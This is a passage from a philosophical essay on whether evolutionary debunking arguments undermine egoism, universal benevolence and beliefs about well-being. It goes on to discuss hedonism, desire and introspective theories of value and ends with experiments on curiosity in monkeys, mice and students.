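Cofnas, in *The Golden Rule* (2022), examined the five traditions and found less agreement than de Lazari-Radek and Singer suppose. He argues that only Christianity treats the Golden Rule as the foundation of morality, and that even there it applies only to people, not to all sentient beings. Leviticus commands people to love their fellow as themselves, but most rabbinic commentators take "fellow" to mean a fellow Jew. The Talmudic sage Hillel did call a version of the rule the whole of the Torah, but a search of classic rabbinic literature found 80 passages that declare something equal to all the commandments, including charity, circumcision and living in Israel. In China, the Confucian philosopher Mencius called his predecessor Mozi a "beast" for teaching that people should care about everyone.

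The Golden Rule is also a much weaker principle than universal benevolence. A man can avoid doing to others what he would dislike himself without giving a stranger's good the same weight as his own. Cofnas's simple explanation for why the rule turns up so often is that moral teachers in many places noticed that people behave better when they imagine themselves in someone else's position.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer had conceded in 2014 that these rules do not require universal benevolence, but maintained that they do require impartiality. Mozi himself and some eighteenth-century Anglicans might be better examples for them, because they held that everyone's good counts equally, at least among human beings. But Mozi argued from the impartiality of Heaven, and the Anglicans from the will of God. One of the Anglicans, John Gay, asked how the good of mankind could oblige him to lay down his life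 if doing so was contrary to his own happiness. He thought only God's power to reward and punish could supply the obligation. These writers reached a similar conclusion but did not find it self-evident. Crisp adds that an egoist could collect quotations too, because the same traditions generally allow or even require some self-love.

### Does selection favour egoism?

The claim that evolution undermines egoism has met equally strong objections. Kahane argues that de Lazari-Radek and Singer target the wrong belief. Selection probably explains why people think they have a reason to promote their own good, but universal benevolence also implies that they have this reason, since it counts everyone's good, including their own. Egoism is the much stranger view that they have a reason to promote *only* their own good. A thoroughgoing egoist would have done badly in the small communities of the distant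 past, because neighbours who knew her would have refused to cooperate. Kahane suggests that, if anything, evolution explains why most people reject egoism.

Crisp likewise expects selection to produce concern for kin with some bias towards oneself, which is neither egoism nor impartiality. On this view, both of Sidgwick's principles depart from what selection favoured, and neither has an advantage. Singer and de Lazari-Radek agree that selection would not favour pure egoism, but argue that impartiality departs further from what it would favour. A woman who saves her own life can still have children and help her relatives, but if she gives it up for a stranger, she normally gets no reproductive benefit.

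That seems right, but it turns a clear contrast into a difference of degree. Singer and de Lazari-Radek now call their debunking argument "persuasive but not decisive". They still rely on it against Derek Parfit, who described a shipwreck in which you can save either yourself or a stranger with a longer life expectancy, and thought you would have sufficient reason to save yourself. They answer that the stranger would lose more years of life, and that the only support for Parfit's view is an intuition they have tried to debunk. A reader who finds the debunking argument indecisive can reasonably still give that intuition some weight.

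Common-sense morality includes more than favouring one's family. Hooker (2016), in *Wrongness, Evolutionary Debunking, Public Rules*, also defends parts of it against the evolutionary argument. For example, we judge that a large benefit to an elderly, infertile relative should come before a small benefit to a young, fertile one, although the opposite choice would better spread our genes. Singer and de Lazari-Radek reply that this judgement follows from universal benevolence, which favours larger benefits whoever receives them. They then consider a case in which the elderly relative also comes before a stranger who would benefit even more. They suggest that this priority may arise because people learn their morals from parents and elders, who have an interest in teaching the young to look after them.

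The reply is ingenious, but it uses a speculative story about upbringing to cast doubt on a moral belief. If such stories can discredit favouritism towards one's elders, they could also discredit universal benevolence.

### Explaining benevolence away

Cofnas offers a story of this kind, which he calls a how-possibly explanation, a term from the philosophy of biology. Such an explanation relies on causes that are known to operate, but the circumstances in which they operated are a guess. He gives the example of people who believe in an afterlife because they had visions of one when close to death. Scientists don't know exactly what produces the visions, but they can describe ways a failing brain might do so. If one of these is plausible, the visions alone are a weak reason to believe in an afterlife.

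Cofnas starts his explanation of universal benevolence with four features of human psychology: people feel empathy, pursue their own interests, try to make their moral judgements consistent, and draw sharper or softer lines between their own group and outsiders depending on circumstances. He then considers late eighteenth-century Britain, where Jeremy Bentham formulated the utilitarian principle. Britain had become secure and rich after winning the Seven Years' War, and its merchants benefited from peaceful trade with foreigners, although they also traded in slaves. Cofnas thinks these conditions made people more inclined to sympathise with outsiders. Philosophers who wanted to be consistent then had to say why race should matter, and some went on to ask why species should. Bentham answered that what matters about animals is whether they can suffer.

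Applying a concern consistently does not by itself justify it, as an example of Kahane's that Cofnas repeats shows. A man has a compulsion to count every blade of grass in his garden. When someone points out that his garden isn't special, he concludes that he ought to count all the grass on earth. He has become more consistent, but if he had no good reason to count the grass in his garden, he has no good reason to count the rest. Similarly, someone who extends an evolved concern for her family to everyone may only have made that concern wider.

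Consistency doesn't require people who care about their own good to care about everyone's. An egoist who says that everyone should pursue their own good gives everyone the same advice and makes no exception for herself. Universal benevolence also requires the claim that a good's being one's own cannot make it more important. That claim may well be correct, but it doesn't follow from consistency alone.

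The fourth feature in Cofnas's list comes from Buchanan and Powell, who proposed in 2018 that people's morality becomes more or less inclusive depending on the threats around them. According to Cofnas, disease, scarcity and physical danger make people more loyal to their group and more hostile to outsiders, while safer conditions make them more tolerant. If this is right, Singer and de Lazari-Radek are too quick to say that selection would produce no concern for outsiders with whom people did not expect to cooperate. Ancestors who became less hostile when strangers posed little threat would have gained from contact with them.

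But this explains only part of universal benevolence. A villager who welcomes traders in a good year does not count their welfare as equal to her children's, and may shut them out when there is an epidemic. Universal benevolence does not allow the weight given to people's welfare to change in this way. It also covers animals, which nobody could have gained from including in a coalition. The connection with safety isn't perfect either, since Mozi taught inclusive care during the Warring States period, a time of economic growth but also violent conflict. Selection may therefore explain why people are sometimes open to impartial arguments without explaining why anyone accepts an impartial conclusion.

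Cofnas admits that his account is speculative, and he thinks Street's is too. He argues that if speculative explanations can undermine moral beliefs, his undermines universal benevolence. If they cannot, de Lazari-Radek and Singer's case against egoism and family loyalty fails, and so does Street's case against realism. The philosopher FitzPatrick objects that a rival explanation debunks a belief only if the explanation is correct. Cofnas replies that people should not believe in non-natural moral facts when familiar causes could explain their beliefs equally well. His reply therefore threatens only a realism that adds such facts to the natural world.

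A realist can still question the "either/or", because some speculative explanations are better than others. The link between kinship and favouritism recurs across many species, whereas Cofnas's story about Britain depends on one country in one period. De Lazari-Radek and Singer can fairly say that family loyalty is more suspect than benevolence, but they can no longer say that benevolence isn't suspect at all.

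In *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology*, Andes (2019) compares benevolence with prudence and concludes that both are open to debunking. He draws on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who holds that people usually make moral judgements through quick emotional reactions and find reasons for them afterwards. Andes points out that de Lazari-Radek and Singer cite Haidt's work but don't discuss what his general theory would imply for benevolence. If the theory is right, Sidgwick's conviction that everyone counts equally may also have begun as an emotional reaction.

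Andes considers another objection more important. De Lazari-Radek and Singer agree with Sidgwick that reason can grasp self-evident principles, and they accept that explaining what caused a fundamental belief does not show it to be irrational. But if benevolence can be a genuine insight whatever caused people to believe it, so can egoism. Andes concludes that either both principles are debunked or neither is, and that Sidgwick's dualism has not been refuted. De Lazari-Radek and Singer could answer that a belief may be a genuine insight and still deserve less trust if something other than insight would have produced it anyway. That would justify leaning towards benevolence, but not the stronger claim that all reasons for action are impartial.

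### Crisp's two planets

Roger Crisp defended something like Sidgwick's dualism when he introduced a discussion of the 2012 paper on a philosophy blog soon after it appeared. He has since moved closer to de Lazari-Radek and Singer, though for reasons that depend less on evolution. He now treats each principle as one reason among others, which stronger reasons can outweigh. He asks the reader to imagine two actions that involve exactly the same injustice, but one produces more happiness. If there are no other relevant differences, he thinks no reasonable person could deny that there is a reason to choose the action that produces more happiness.

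He then imagines two outcomes that differ only in who benefits. In one he does better and an innocent stranger does worse, and in the other their positions are reversed. He is more inclined to suspect that evolution is responsible for his preference here than in the case about injustice. That choice depends on how much value there is, while this one depends on which person he is, which he considers a less secure basis for a rational judgement.

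To support this, Crisp describes two distant planets. The beings on the first are willing to sacrifice value for no reason. Those on the second are entirely unselfish, give no weight to which individual they are, and will sacrifice their own good for others. Crisp finds it easier to doubt the rationality of the first group. If he is right, rejecting egoism is less of a failure of reason than rejecting the idea that more value is better than less.

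The comparison works against egoism, but it supports impartiality less than it may appear to. Wasting value for no reason is a mistake about direction, and an egoist can condemn it as readily as a utilitarian, since she doesn't want to waste her own good either. This is clearer in the comparison with Ann, Ben and Cara, where preferring C to B makes everyone worse off without favouring anyone. To test impartiality itself, Crisp would need a third planet, whose inhabitants never waste anything but each care somewhat more about their own lives. Many people would find them perfectly rational. Evolution also probably explains the dislike of waste, because animals that threw away food or effort would have left fewer descendants.

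Crisp's second argument concerns what a person is. Egoism requires a self that lasts through time and whose future good is especially important to it. The Buddhist view that there are only moments of consciousness, with no lasting self behind them, has come to seem more plausible to him. If that view is right, more well-being could still be better, but it would be hard to say whose good an egoist should promote. This would give impartiality a basis that does not depend on anyone's sympathies. Crisp concedes, though, that if the self is just a connected series of experiences, an egoist can still try to make her own series as good as possible. Only the more radical view that there is no lasting self at all threatens egoism, and that view is at least as controversial as universal benevolence.

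Crisp doesn't claim to have settled the matter. He thinks philosophers who recognise their critics as equally competent should suspend judgement, even if their own view still seems true to them. That advice also applies to universal benevolence. Many careful people don't find the principle self-evident, which counts against treating it as established by self-evidence.

### Impartiality on its own

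The idea that swapping two individuals leaves an outcome's value unchanged can be stated for any beings whose lives can go better or worse, without mentioning human feelings or preferences. Its content is therefore independent of evolved human motives, but it is less clear whether its origin is. Selection probably didn't favour equal concern for everyone, but it did favour the empathy that many people extend when they arrive at the idea. The justification rests mainly on the thought that being a particular individual doesn't make one's good more important. Evolution gives less reason to distrust that thought than to distrust favouritism towards one's family, but this doesn't positively support it.

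Even a complete defence of the idea that no one should be given special weight would not supply an ultimate goal. An agent who accepted the idea could still aim to maximise happiness, protect the worst off or make everyone miserable. Before she could act on it, she would need to know what makes a life go well and why that is worth promoting.

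## What welfare consists in

Philosophers give three main kinds of answer to the question of what makes a life go well. Hedonists hold that well-being is pleasure and freedom from pain. Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. Other philosophers list goods, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, that they think improve a life whether or not the person enjoys or wants them. The list can have just one item, as in an ascetic ideal whose only good is the contemplation of deep philosophical truths.

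### Two lives, three scores

Suppose Marta runs a busy café. She laughs a lot and sleeps well, but she wanted to be a surgeon and live abroad, and she did neither. Paul lives alone and has arthritis. He wrote the history of his town, as he had always meant to, made peace with his brother, and spends three hours every morning thinking about the nature of time.

A hedonist could score each life by taking the pleasant feeling in an average day and subtracting the unpleasant feeling. Marta might score 9 − 3 = 6 and Paul 4 − 5 = −1. A desire theorist could add up the strengths of the desires each person satisfied and subtract the strengths of those they didn't. If Marta satisfied her desire to run a good café (strength 4) but not her desires to be a surgeon (8) and to live abroad (5), she scores 4 − 8 − 5 = −9. If Paul satisfied his desires to write his book (8) and to make peace with his brother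 (6) but not his desire to be free of pain (5), he scores 8 + 6 − 5 = 9. A believer in the ascetic ideal would count hours of contemplation.

| Theory | What it counts | Marta | Paul | Better life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Pleasant minus unpleasant feeling | 6 | −1 | Marta's |
| Desire satisfaction | Satisfied minus unsatisfied desires | −9 | 9 | Paul's |
| Ascetic ideal | Daily hours of contemplation | 0 | 3 | Paul's |

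Real lives would be far harder to measure, but better measurement would not remove the disagreement. Desire theory and the ascetic ideal both favour Paul, but only by coincidence. If he had wanted fame and money as much as he wanted the book and the reconciliation, and had got neither, his desire score would be −8 − 6 − 5 = −19, well below Marta's, but he would still have his three hours of philosophy. A drug that cured his arthritis would improve his life according to the hedonist and the desire theorist, but not the ascetic. So a teacher who cares equally about all her pupils can't tell from that alone whether to encourage them to live like Marta or like Paul.

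Philosophers usually test theories of welfare against people's reactions to cases. Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine that would give people any experiences they liked while their bodies floated in a tank. Many people say they would refuse to plug in, which suggests that they care about more than how their lives feel. But natural selection might explain their reluctance, since an ancestor who was content with the feeling of having eaten would have starved. If an evolutionary explanation of an intuition is a reason to distrust it, there is reason to distrust much of the evidence about well-being.

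### Kahane's dilemma

De Lazari-Radek and Singer did treat such explanations as a reason for distrust when they argued against egoism and family loyalty. For the sake of argument, Kahane grants them that selection explains those attitudes and doesn't explain belief in universal benevolence. He then applies their reasoning to well-being. In outline:

1. A belief loses its justification if it comes from a process that does not track the truth, unless it has some other support.
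2. Selection led people to favour themselves and their families, whether or not they ought to. So partiality loses its justification.
3. Selection also led people to think that pain is bad, whether or not it is. So that belief loses its justification too.
4. Anyone who wants to keep the belief about pain must find either a fault in this reasoning or some other support.
5. Partialists, who think people may give extra weight to themselves and those close to them, can then defend their own view in the same way.

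The evolutionary explanation of people's attitude to pain needs very little speculation. Street imagines a creature that enjoys and seeks out the feeling of its bones breaking. It would leave far fewer descendants than one that hated the feeling. Kahane thinks that if evolution explains any evaluative belief, it explains the belief that pain is bad.

If Kahane is right, universal benevolence is not undermined but gives no guidance, because people no longer have any reason to think that pleasure, love or anything else is good for them. De Lazari-Radek and Singer had anticipated part of this problem in 2012. They answered that if every theory of well-being has an evolutionary explanation, these explanations give no reason to prefer one theory over another, and some theory may still be true. Kahane compares this to members of a cult who disagree about why their leader is great, and then discover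 that they admire him only because someone brainwashed them. They shouldn't resume their disagreement as if nothing had happened, because they no longer have any reason to think he is great at all.

Evolutionary explanations also threaten some theories of welfare more than others. Beliefs about pleasure and pain are the easiest to explain, and beliefs about satisfying desires are probably almost as easy. According to Kahane, the views most likely to survive are ones that few people hold, such as the ascetic ideal, a life of celibate communion with God, or a Nietzschean pursuit of aesthetic perfection whose followers might even revel in pain. These views are much further from common sense than Singer's utilitarianism. Kahane adds that it would be odd if removing every evolutionary influence from ethics left a theory that some people had already defended.

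Paul's way of life therefore has the advantage that "contemplate philosophical truths" mentions no feelings or preferences, and that selection seems unlikely to have favoured doing it for three hours a day. But a goal isn't worth adopting just because it lacks an evolutionary explanation, as the paperclip example showed. Kahane also allows that ascetic ideals may have some other source that doesn't track the truth, such as a useful social function.

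Most people, including Kahane, would say that any argument leading to this result must have gone wrong, because suffering is plainly bad. They would then be trusting a strong intuition over an argument, which Singer has criticised his opponents for doing.

Other defences of pain's badness have the same drawback. One could deny that selection explains the belief that pain is bad, but it would then be hard to maintain that selection explains self-interest. The belief that I should look after myself doesn't affect what I do until I have some idea of what is good for me, and someone who put himself first but thought that injuries were good for him would not survive long. Kahane argues that if selection favoured self-interest, it must have favoured it together with ordinary views about pain, pleasure and death.

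Parfit holds that reason independently confirms that pain is bad. But many parents would say the same of their duty to put their own children first, and Sidgwick found egoism as credible on reflection as benevolence. Those who give a third-factor reply, as Skarsaune does, assume that pain is bad in order to explain why people are right to think so, but a partialist can equally assume that family ties matter. Making the badness of pain true by definition doesn't help either. Someone who denies that pain is bad says something strange but intelligible, and Kahane doubts that a convention about words could give pain its horrid badness.

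The remaining option is to give up evaluative realism. The badness of pain is then safe from the evolutionary argument, but so is partiality. Equal concern for everyone also becomes very hard to defend, because most people's attitudes are far from impartial. Kahane thinks many people would still prefer this to a realism that kept universal benevolence but lost the badness of pain, and he wonders whether de Lazari-Radek and Singer would prefer it too.

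The dilemma is strong, but it doesn't show that every defence of the view that pain is bad works equally well for partiality. Reflection might leave people slightly less sure that they should favour their children and no less sure that agony is bad. Kahane replies that if reflection alone could refute partiality, nobody would need to mention evolution. But reflection might only weaken the case for partiality, and the evolutionary argument could then defeat what remains. To use this answer, de Lazari-Radek and Singer would need evidence for the badness of pain that has no counterpart for family loyalty.

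### Where the hatred of pain came from

In their 2014 book, de Lazari-Radek and Singer offered a difference of this kind. Pain feels bad enough to make people avoid it even if they don't believe that it is bad. That belief would therefore have given our ancestors no advantage, and selection would not have favoured it. The two philosophers contrasted it with the belief that incest is wrong. Some people are sexually attracted to relatives, and this belief can help them resist the attraction when others in the group share and enforce it.

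The contrast isn't as sharp as this suggests. Disgust already keeps most people away from incest, while masochists and ascetics show that the feeling of pain doesn't always make people avoid it. If selection doesn't favour a belief when a strong feeling already produces the same behaviour, then it didn't favour the belief that incest is wrong either. The more serious weakness is that selection can influence a belief without favouring it directly. It could have favoured the dislike of pain, and people who disliked pain could then have concluded that it was bad. The belief would be a by-product of a disposition that spread for reasons unrelated to whether the belief is true.

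Bramble (2017), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments and Our Shared Hatred of Pain*, starts from the same observation about motivation. An animal that already hates pain gains little from also believing that pain is bad for it. The belief might even do harm by making the animal focus on immediate relief when it should be protecting its young. But he sees that the belief could be a by-product of the hatred, so he asks where the hatred came from.

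Bramble suggests that the earliest creatures with feelings already hated pain, but that injuries did not yet cause it. Through random mutation, some of them came to feel pain when they were injured. Because they hated the feeling, they avoided injury better than their rivals and left more offspring. On this account, selection explains why injury is painful but not why creatures hate pain. Bramble points out that the usual story, in which selection favoured animals that hated being hurt, takes for granted that injuries hurt.

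A realist can then explain the original hatred as a response to the fact that pain is bad. Bramble thinks this fact might be so obvious that even a very simple creature could not help noticing it. He means only that the creature is aware in some way that something bad is going on, not that it has thoughts about value. Selection would then have made use of a true insight instead of producing a useful illusion.

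He admits that the feeling and the hatred could instead have evolved together, because it is easier to build an animal that hates one signal, which every kind of injury triggers, than one with a separate aversion to each danger. If so, he accepts that the belief in pain's badness has been debunked. But he finds this implausible, because any feeling would have worked if pain's only function were to be hated, whereas pain seems to deserve our hatred in a way that no other feeling does.

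This is a weak reason to reject what looks like the simpler account. If creatures evolved to hate a feeling, it would presumably seem to them worth hating. Bramble answers that they would only need to want it not to occur, and people want many things not to occur without finding them awful in the way that pain is awful. But a mild preference would not make an animal stop what it was doing and pull its foot out of a fire. Pain has to take over the animal's attention, so selection would have favored making it overwhelming and not just unwelcome.

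Bramble's order of events is also harder to believe than the usual one, because it requires creatures that could feel pain, and hated it, before pain was connected with bodily damage. It is hard to see why they would have had that ability or what use it would have been. He concedes in a footnote that the original hatred might have an explanation that involves neither usefulness nor value, but he doesn't explore that possibility. His account shows that the usual explanation isn't the only possible one, but it gives a neutral reader little reason to prefer his.

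It also matters whether the awfulness of pain belongs to the feeling itself. After certain drugs or operations, some patients report that they still have the same sensation but that it no longer bothers them. Street takes this as evidence that an ordinary pain has two parts, a sensation and an unreflective dislike of it, even if people can rarely tell them apart.

Street uses the distinction to set realists a second dilemma. The first option is that a sensation can be a pain even if the person doesn't dislike it. Street imagines a patient with a broken leg who takes a miracle drug and comes to enjoy the sensation in his leg. He still has a good reason to let the leg heal, because he needs to walk, but it seems wrong to insist that the sensation itself gives him a reason to get rid of it. And if people can enjoy such sensations, the fact that nearly everyone dislikes them needs explaining,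 and selection readily explains it. The second option is that a sensation counts as a pain only if the person dislikes it. Street says that its badness then depends on that person's attitude, as anti-realists claim.

Realists such as Thomas Nagel and Derek Parfit can accept that dislike is part of what makes a sensation painful. They claim that once someone is in agony, her agony is bad whatever she *believes* about it. A martyr who has persuaded herself that her agony is good would still be mistaken. This is still a kind of realism, but it accepts that what is bad for a creature depends partly on its likes and dislikes.

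### Letting desires decide

A more thorough version of this compromise treats ethics as objective and well-being as subjective. On this hybrid view, torture is wrong whatever anyone thinks of it, but pain is bad for a person because she dislikes it. Selection made people want pleasure and dislike pain, and because people know what they want, they are right that pleasure is good for them and pain is bad for them. If selection had made them want pain, they would have correctly believed that pain was good for them. The evolutionary argument therefore doesn't threaten these beliefs, just as it doesn't threaten an anti-realist's.

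Universal benevolence could remain an objective principle, defended as de Lazari-Radek and Singer defended it, while each individual's desires would determine what was good for her. Many utilitarians already hold a desire theory of welfare. Hedonists can accept such a theory if they understand pleasure as a favourable attitude to an experience, but not if they understand it as a particular sensation that is good whether or not anyone likes it.

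Critics may suspect that this is a convenient way to avoid the argument. Some psychologists think that religious faith is an adaptation, but a believer couldn't rescue her faith by claiming that God's existence depends on her attitudes. The hybrid view needs support that has nothing to do with evolution, and the philosopher Peter Railton provides some. He argued that something can't be good for a person if it wouldn't appeal to him at all even when he was rational and well informed. Wrongness doesn't seem to depend on a person's attitudes in this way. To find out whether Charles Manson's life as a killer was good *for him*, we would probably need to know what he wanted and enjoyed, but we don't need to know this to say that what he did was wrong.

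People who think the ascetic ideal is good for everyone will reject Railton's argument, as will people who think a contented life in the experience machine is a poor one. The hybrid view still has some substance.

The desire theory of welfare has more trouble with its own basic principle, that whatever satisfies people's desires is good for them. Whether health is good for Marta may depend on what she wants, but the principle is supposed to be true regardless of anyone's attitudes, so an evolutionary explanation of why people believe it could undermine it after all. Defenders reply that such a general belief would have brought little evolutionary advantage. Ordinary desires already move people to act, so a further desire to have one's desires satisfied would add little. Selection would also sometimes have favoured resisting a desire, such as a desire for a best friend's partner. Defenders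 suggest that people instead noticed that pleasure, health and other things they wanted seemed good for them, and used reason to generalise.

The reply may be right about how people arrived at the principle, but it doesn't justify the principle. The examples people generalised from seemed good to them because selection had given them the relevant desires. The man who counted grass generalised too, and he was no better justified. Unless there is some independent reason to think that satisfying a desire is good for the person who has it, the principle is no better supported than the examples. Railton doesn't provide such a reason, since he argues only that a person's good must be able to engage her, not that everything she wants is good for her.

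The hybrid view also brings evolved desires back into the goal. "Satisfy everyone's desires as far as possible" mentions preferences, so it isn't independent in content. It doesn't mention human preferences in particular, and an agent could apply it to any creature that wants things. But the agent can't act on it without particular desires to satisfy, and the right actions would be quite different for philosophers descended from lions. An agent applying the goal to human beings would supply sweet food, status and company, largely because selection made people want them.

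The agent has to count even desires that favor particular people, such as a father's wish that his daughter do better than other children, although she gives his wish no more weight than anyone else's equally strong wish. She could exclude desires about other people, or desires that people would lose on reflection, but she would need a principle for doing so, and critics could ask where that principle came from.

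### Looking inward

Someone with a severe toothache seems to feel its badness directly, rather than working it out from what she wants. Hewitt (2008), in *Normative Qualia and a Robust Moral Realism*, made this the basis of a theory of value, which she later developed in a book under the name Sharon Hewitt Rawlette. She argues that all pleasant experiences share a felt quality that people can describe accurately only as goodness, and that all unpleasant experiences share a felt quality of badness. On her view, people get their concepts of good and bad from these qualities. The badness of a toothache is objective, in her sense, because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of it.

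The philosopher G. E. Moore argued against definitions of this kind. If "good" simply meant "pleasant", it would be pointless to ask whether pleasure is good, but the question seems reasonable. Hewitt answers that people often use "good" to mean good all things considered, including a thing's effects. A man enjoying a fourth glass of wine may wonder whether the pleasure is a good thing, but his doubt is about the next morning rather than the feeling itself.

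Kahane's dilemma would be much weaker if people could observe the badness of pain, because they can't observe the importance of family loyalty in the same way. Sinhababu defends this difference in *The epistemic argument for hedonism*. He argues that most ways of forming moral beliefs are unreliable, because people have disagreed so widely about morality. In the *Odyssey*, for instance, Odysseus's son Telemachus hangs twelve servant women for being insolent and sleeping with his mother's suitors, and Homer treats this as a minor event on the way to a happy ending. When people disagree this much about objective facts, many of them must be wrong.

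Sinhababu makes an exception for phenomenal introspection, which means attending to an experience and noticing what it is like. People looking at a lemon can notice in this way that the experience is bright. He thinks they can also notice that a pleasure is good. Since an experience exactly like mine would have the same qualities in someone else, I should conclude that other people's pleasures are good too. This leads to concern for everyone's pleasure without any separate intuition about impartiality.

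He also answers Street. An animal that couldn't tell what it was experiencing would have formed poor beliefs about its surroundings, so selection favoured accurate introspection. The belief that pleasure is good is a by-product of this ability. In *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, he compares relying on introspection about pleasure's value to Galileo's use of the telescope. People had checked that the telescope worked on distant objects on earth, which gave them a reason to trust it when it showed moons around Jupiter.

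The comparison would be more convincing if goodness were clearly the same kind of thing as brightness. Telescopes showed the same kinds of things, shapes and points of light, on earth and in the sky. Introspection has a good record of describing experiences as loud, bright or painful, but nobody has checked whether it is right about which experiences are worth having. Selection would have favoured animals that could tell when they were in pain, but this does not ensure that they were also right to think the pain was bad.

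Kahane makes a similar distinction between noticing what pain is like and noticing that it is bad. Realists usually regard the badness of pain as a necessary truth, and he finds it unclear how anyone could learn such a truth by introspection. Natural selection would also have given people in pain a strong tendency to believe that pain is bad, so they can't be confident that they are observing its badness and not just feeling the effects of that tendency.

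How serious this is depends on what goodness is. Non-naturalists think the value of pleasure is a further property, separate from the pleasure itself. Carlsmith objects in *Against meta-ethical hedonism* (2022) that "direct acquaintance" with an experience doesn't explain how anyone could know about this property. That seems right, since a person could know everything about how a pleasure feels and still not know a separate fact about its value.

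Hewitt and Sinhababu avoid the objection by saying that goodness just is a quality of experience. But then they have to explain why anyone should care about this quality in other people. Hewitt says it would be arbitrary to pursue some good experiences and ignore others. An egoist will answer that her choice isn't arbitrary, because the experiences she pursues are her own.

In *Pleasure is goodness; morality is universal*, Sinhababu defines the good as what should please every possible being that can have pleasant or unpleasant feelings about the world. He tries to explain this "should" by arguing that feelings such as hope represent the world, so they should be accurate. A portrait is accurate if it looks like the sitter, and "vroom vroom" if it sounds like a car. By the same standard, hope is accurate about pleasant things because it is pleasant itself. He concludes that everyone should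 hope for pleasure, whatever they happen to hope for now.

But many accurate representations don't resemble what they represent. A thermometer's reading of 20 can be accurate although the reading isn't a temperature, and a hiker's fear of a snake can be accurate even if the snake is calm. Sinhababu argues that sameness between a representation and what it represents is the only natural standard that would make every possible being's pleasure accurate about the same thing. That is a reason to accept the standard only for someone already convinced that morality is the same for all possible beings.

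A useful test of the introspective argument is whether beings with different evolved motives would agree about pleasure. Street's social insects might enjoy the success of their colony, and lion philosophers might enjoy killing a rival's cubs. If they looked inward, they could still agree with humans that pleasure is good, despite getting it from different things. Introspection might lead every species to the same value, whereas third-factor replies allowed each to defend its own.

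Their agreement would show little, though, if "pleasure" meant whatever feeling a creature tries to get more of, because each species would be approving of what selection had made it pursue. If pleasure is instead the particular feeling humans know from experience, a species could have that feeling and hate it. If some animals felt a warm glow of delight whenever they ate something poisonous, selection would have favoured those that found the glow repulsive. According to the introspective argument, these animals would recognise the glow as good if they attended to it carefully enough. Street would expect them to report that it was bad, and many people would probably agree with her. Nobody can settle this by introspection, because humans have nearly always had the feeling and the liking for it together.

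On Hewitt's account, a mind without pleasant or unpleasant feelings would lack the experiences from which people get the concept of goodness. It could learn that other creatures call some of their feelings good, but it would have no evidence from introspection that they were right.

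## Truth-seeking

A mind without pleasant or unpleasant feelings could still learn how far away the nearest star is or what causes a disease, and neither fact depends on what anyone enjoys or wants. Truth therefore looks like a better candidate than welfare for an ultimate goal that does not draw on evolved motives. But people usually look for truths because they are curious, and curiosity may be as much a product of natural selection as hunger.

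### Wanting to know

People usually want truths as a means to something else. A woman who looks up the last bus wants to get home, and if a friend offers her a lift, she stops caring about the timetable. The forum post *maximal curiousity is not useful* describes this as the most common reason to be interested in truth, since true beliefs help people make useful predictions. Its example of a different kind of interest is a child who loves dinosaurs. He wants to know whether stegosaurus lived before tyrannosaurus, even though none of his plans depend on the answer.

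A child who wanted only the feeling of finding something out would be just as happy with a convincing book about invented dinosaurs, as long as nobody told him. Most children would feel cheated if they learned the dinosaurs were invented, which suggests that they wanted the facts too. People can refuse Nozick's experience machine for the same reason.

Wanting truth is also different from wanting to avoid mistakes. Someone could avoid almost all mistakes by believing almost nothing, but that person would hardly be seeking truth.

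### Curiosity in monkeys, mice and students

If natural selection gave people a drive to find things out, other animals might have it too. *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards* (Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka, 2009) reports an experiment with two rhesus macaques. On each trial a monkey chose one of two coloured targets by looking at it, and a few seconds later it got either a big or a small drink of water. The two sizes were equally likely whichever target it chose. One colour was followed by a shape that indicated the size of the coming drink, and the other by a random shape. The monkeys couldn't use the information to get more water, yet one of them chose the informative colour about 80 per cent of the time and the other nearly always.

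The researchers thought a monkey that knew what was coming might enjoy the water more, for instance by tensing its cheeks to swish it around. So they ran another version in which an informative shape always appeared well before the drink, and the monkey's choice only determined whether the shape appeared immediately or after a delay. Both monkeys preferred to know immediately. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the colours, the monkeys switched their choices.

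Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka also recorded from 47 cells in the midbrain that they presumed release dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from rewards. Such cells fire more when an outcome is better than expected and less when it is worse. Many of the cells that responded in this way to water also fired more when the informative target appeared and less when only the random one was available. The difference was larger in the monkey that wanted information more. A comparison of two animals is weak evidence, but in the other monkey the difference was also larger in sessions when it chose information more often.

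In *Orbitofrontal cortex uses distinct codes for different choice attributes*, Blanchard, Hayden and Bromberg-Martin (2015) found that monkeys reliably gave up water to see advance information about a gamble. According to the University of Rochester, where Blanchard and Hayden worked, the monkeys would choose a gamble whose result they would see straight away even when the winnings were up to 25 per cent smaller.

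A team at Columbia University published similar results for mice in July 2026. *Wouldn't you like to know?* (Thau, 2026) describes how thirsty mice could poke their noses into either of two ports, which gave them the same chance of water. At one port, the smell always indicated whether water was coming. The mice chose that port 78 per cent of the time, and still preferred it when it supplied 4 to 6 microlitres less water than the other.

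These experiments show that animals will seek information they can't use, but not why. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka point out that a monkey might be more excited by the shape that signals a big drink than disappointed by the shape that signals a small one. It would then choose the informative target for roughly the same reason some people enjoy gambling. Uncertainty may also be unpleasant. The Zuckerman Institute's *Brain Cells Signaling the Value of Knowledge Discovered in Mice* reports some evidence of this, since mice that had to wait longer for their drink were more likely to choose information. It adds that knowing what is coming might make anticipation more enjoyable.

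The review *To know or not to know?* gives some of the evidence that animals are curious in something like the human sense. For example, both monkeys and humans want information more when they are more uncertain. *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* describes experiments in which monkeys most preferred a target that always led to a clear cue, then one that did so half the time, then one that never did. Curious animals would choose in this order, but so might animals that simply enjoyed looking forward to a big drink.

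The monkeys seem to have wanted news about something they cared about, not just less uncertainty. The University of Rochester reports that they were more curious when the stakes were higher. A wish to reduce uncertainty doesn't seem to explain this on its own, because if a drink is equally likely to be big or small, finding out which removes the same amount of uncertainty whether the sizes differ by a drop or a cupful.

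Human curiosity has a wider range. In *The Wick in the Candle of Learning* (2009), Kang, Hsu and colleagues scanned the brains of 19 students while the students read 40 trivia questions. The students guessed each answer silently, rated their curiosity from 1 to 7, and said how confident they were. When they were more curious, the left caudate was more active. This region is also active when people anticipate rewards such as money. Kang and colleagues accept that the scans alone can't rule out other explanations, such as closer attention.

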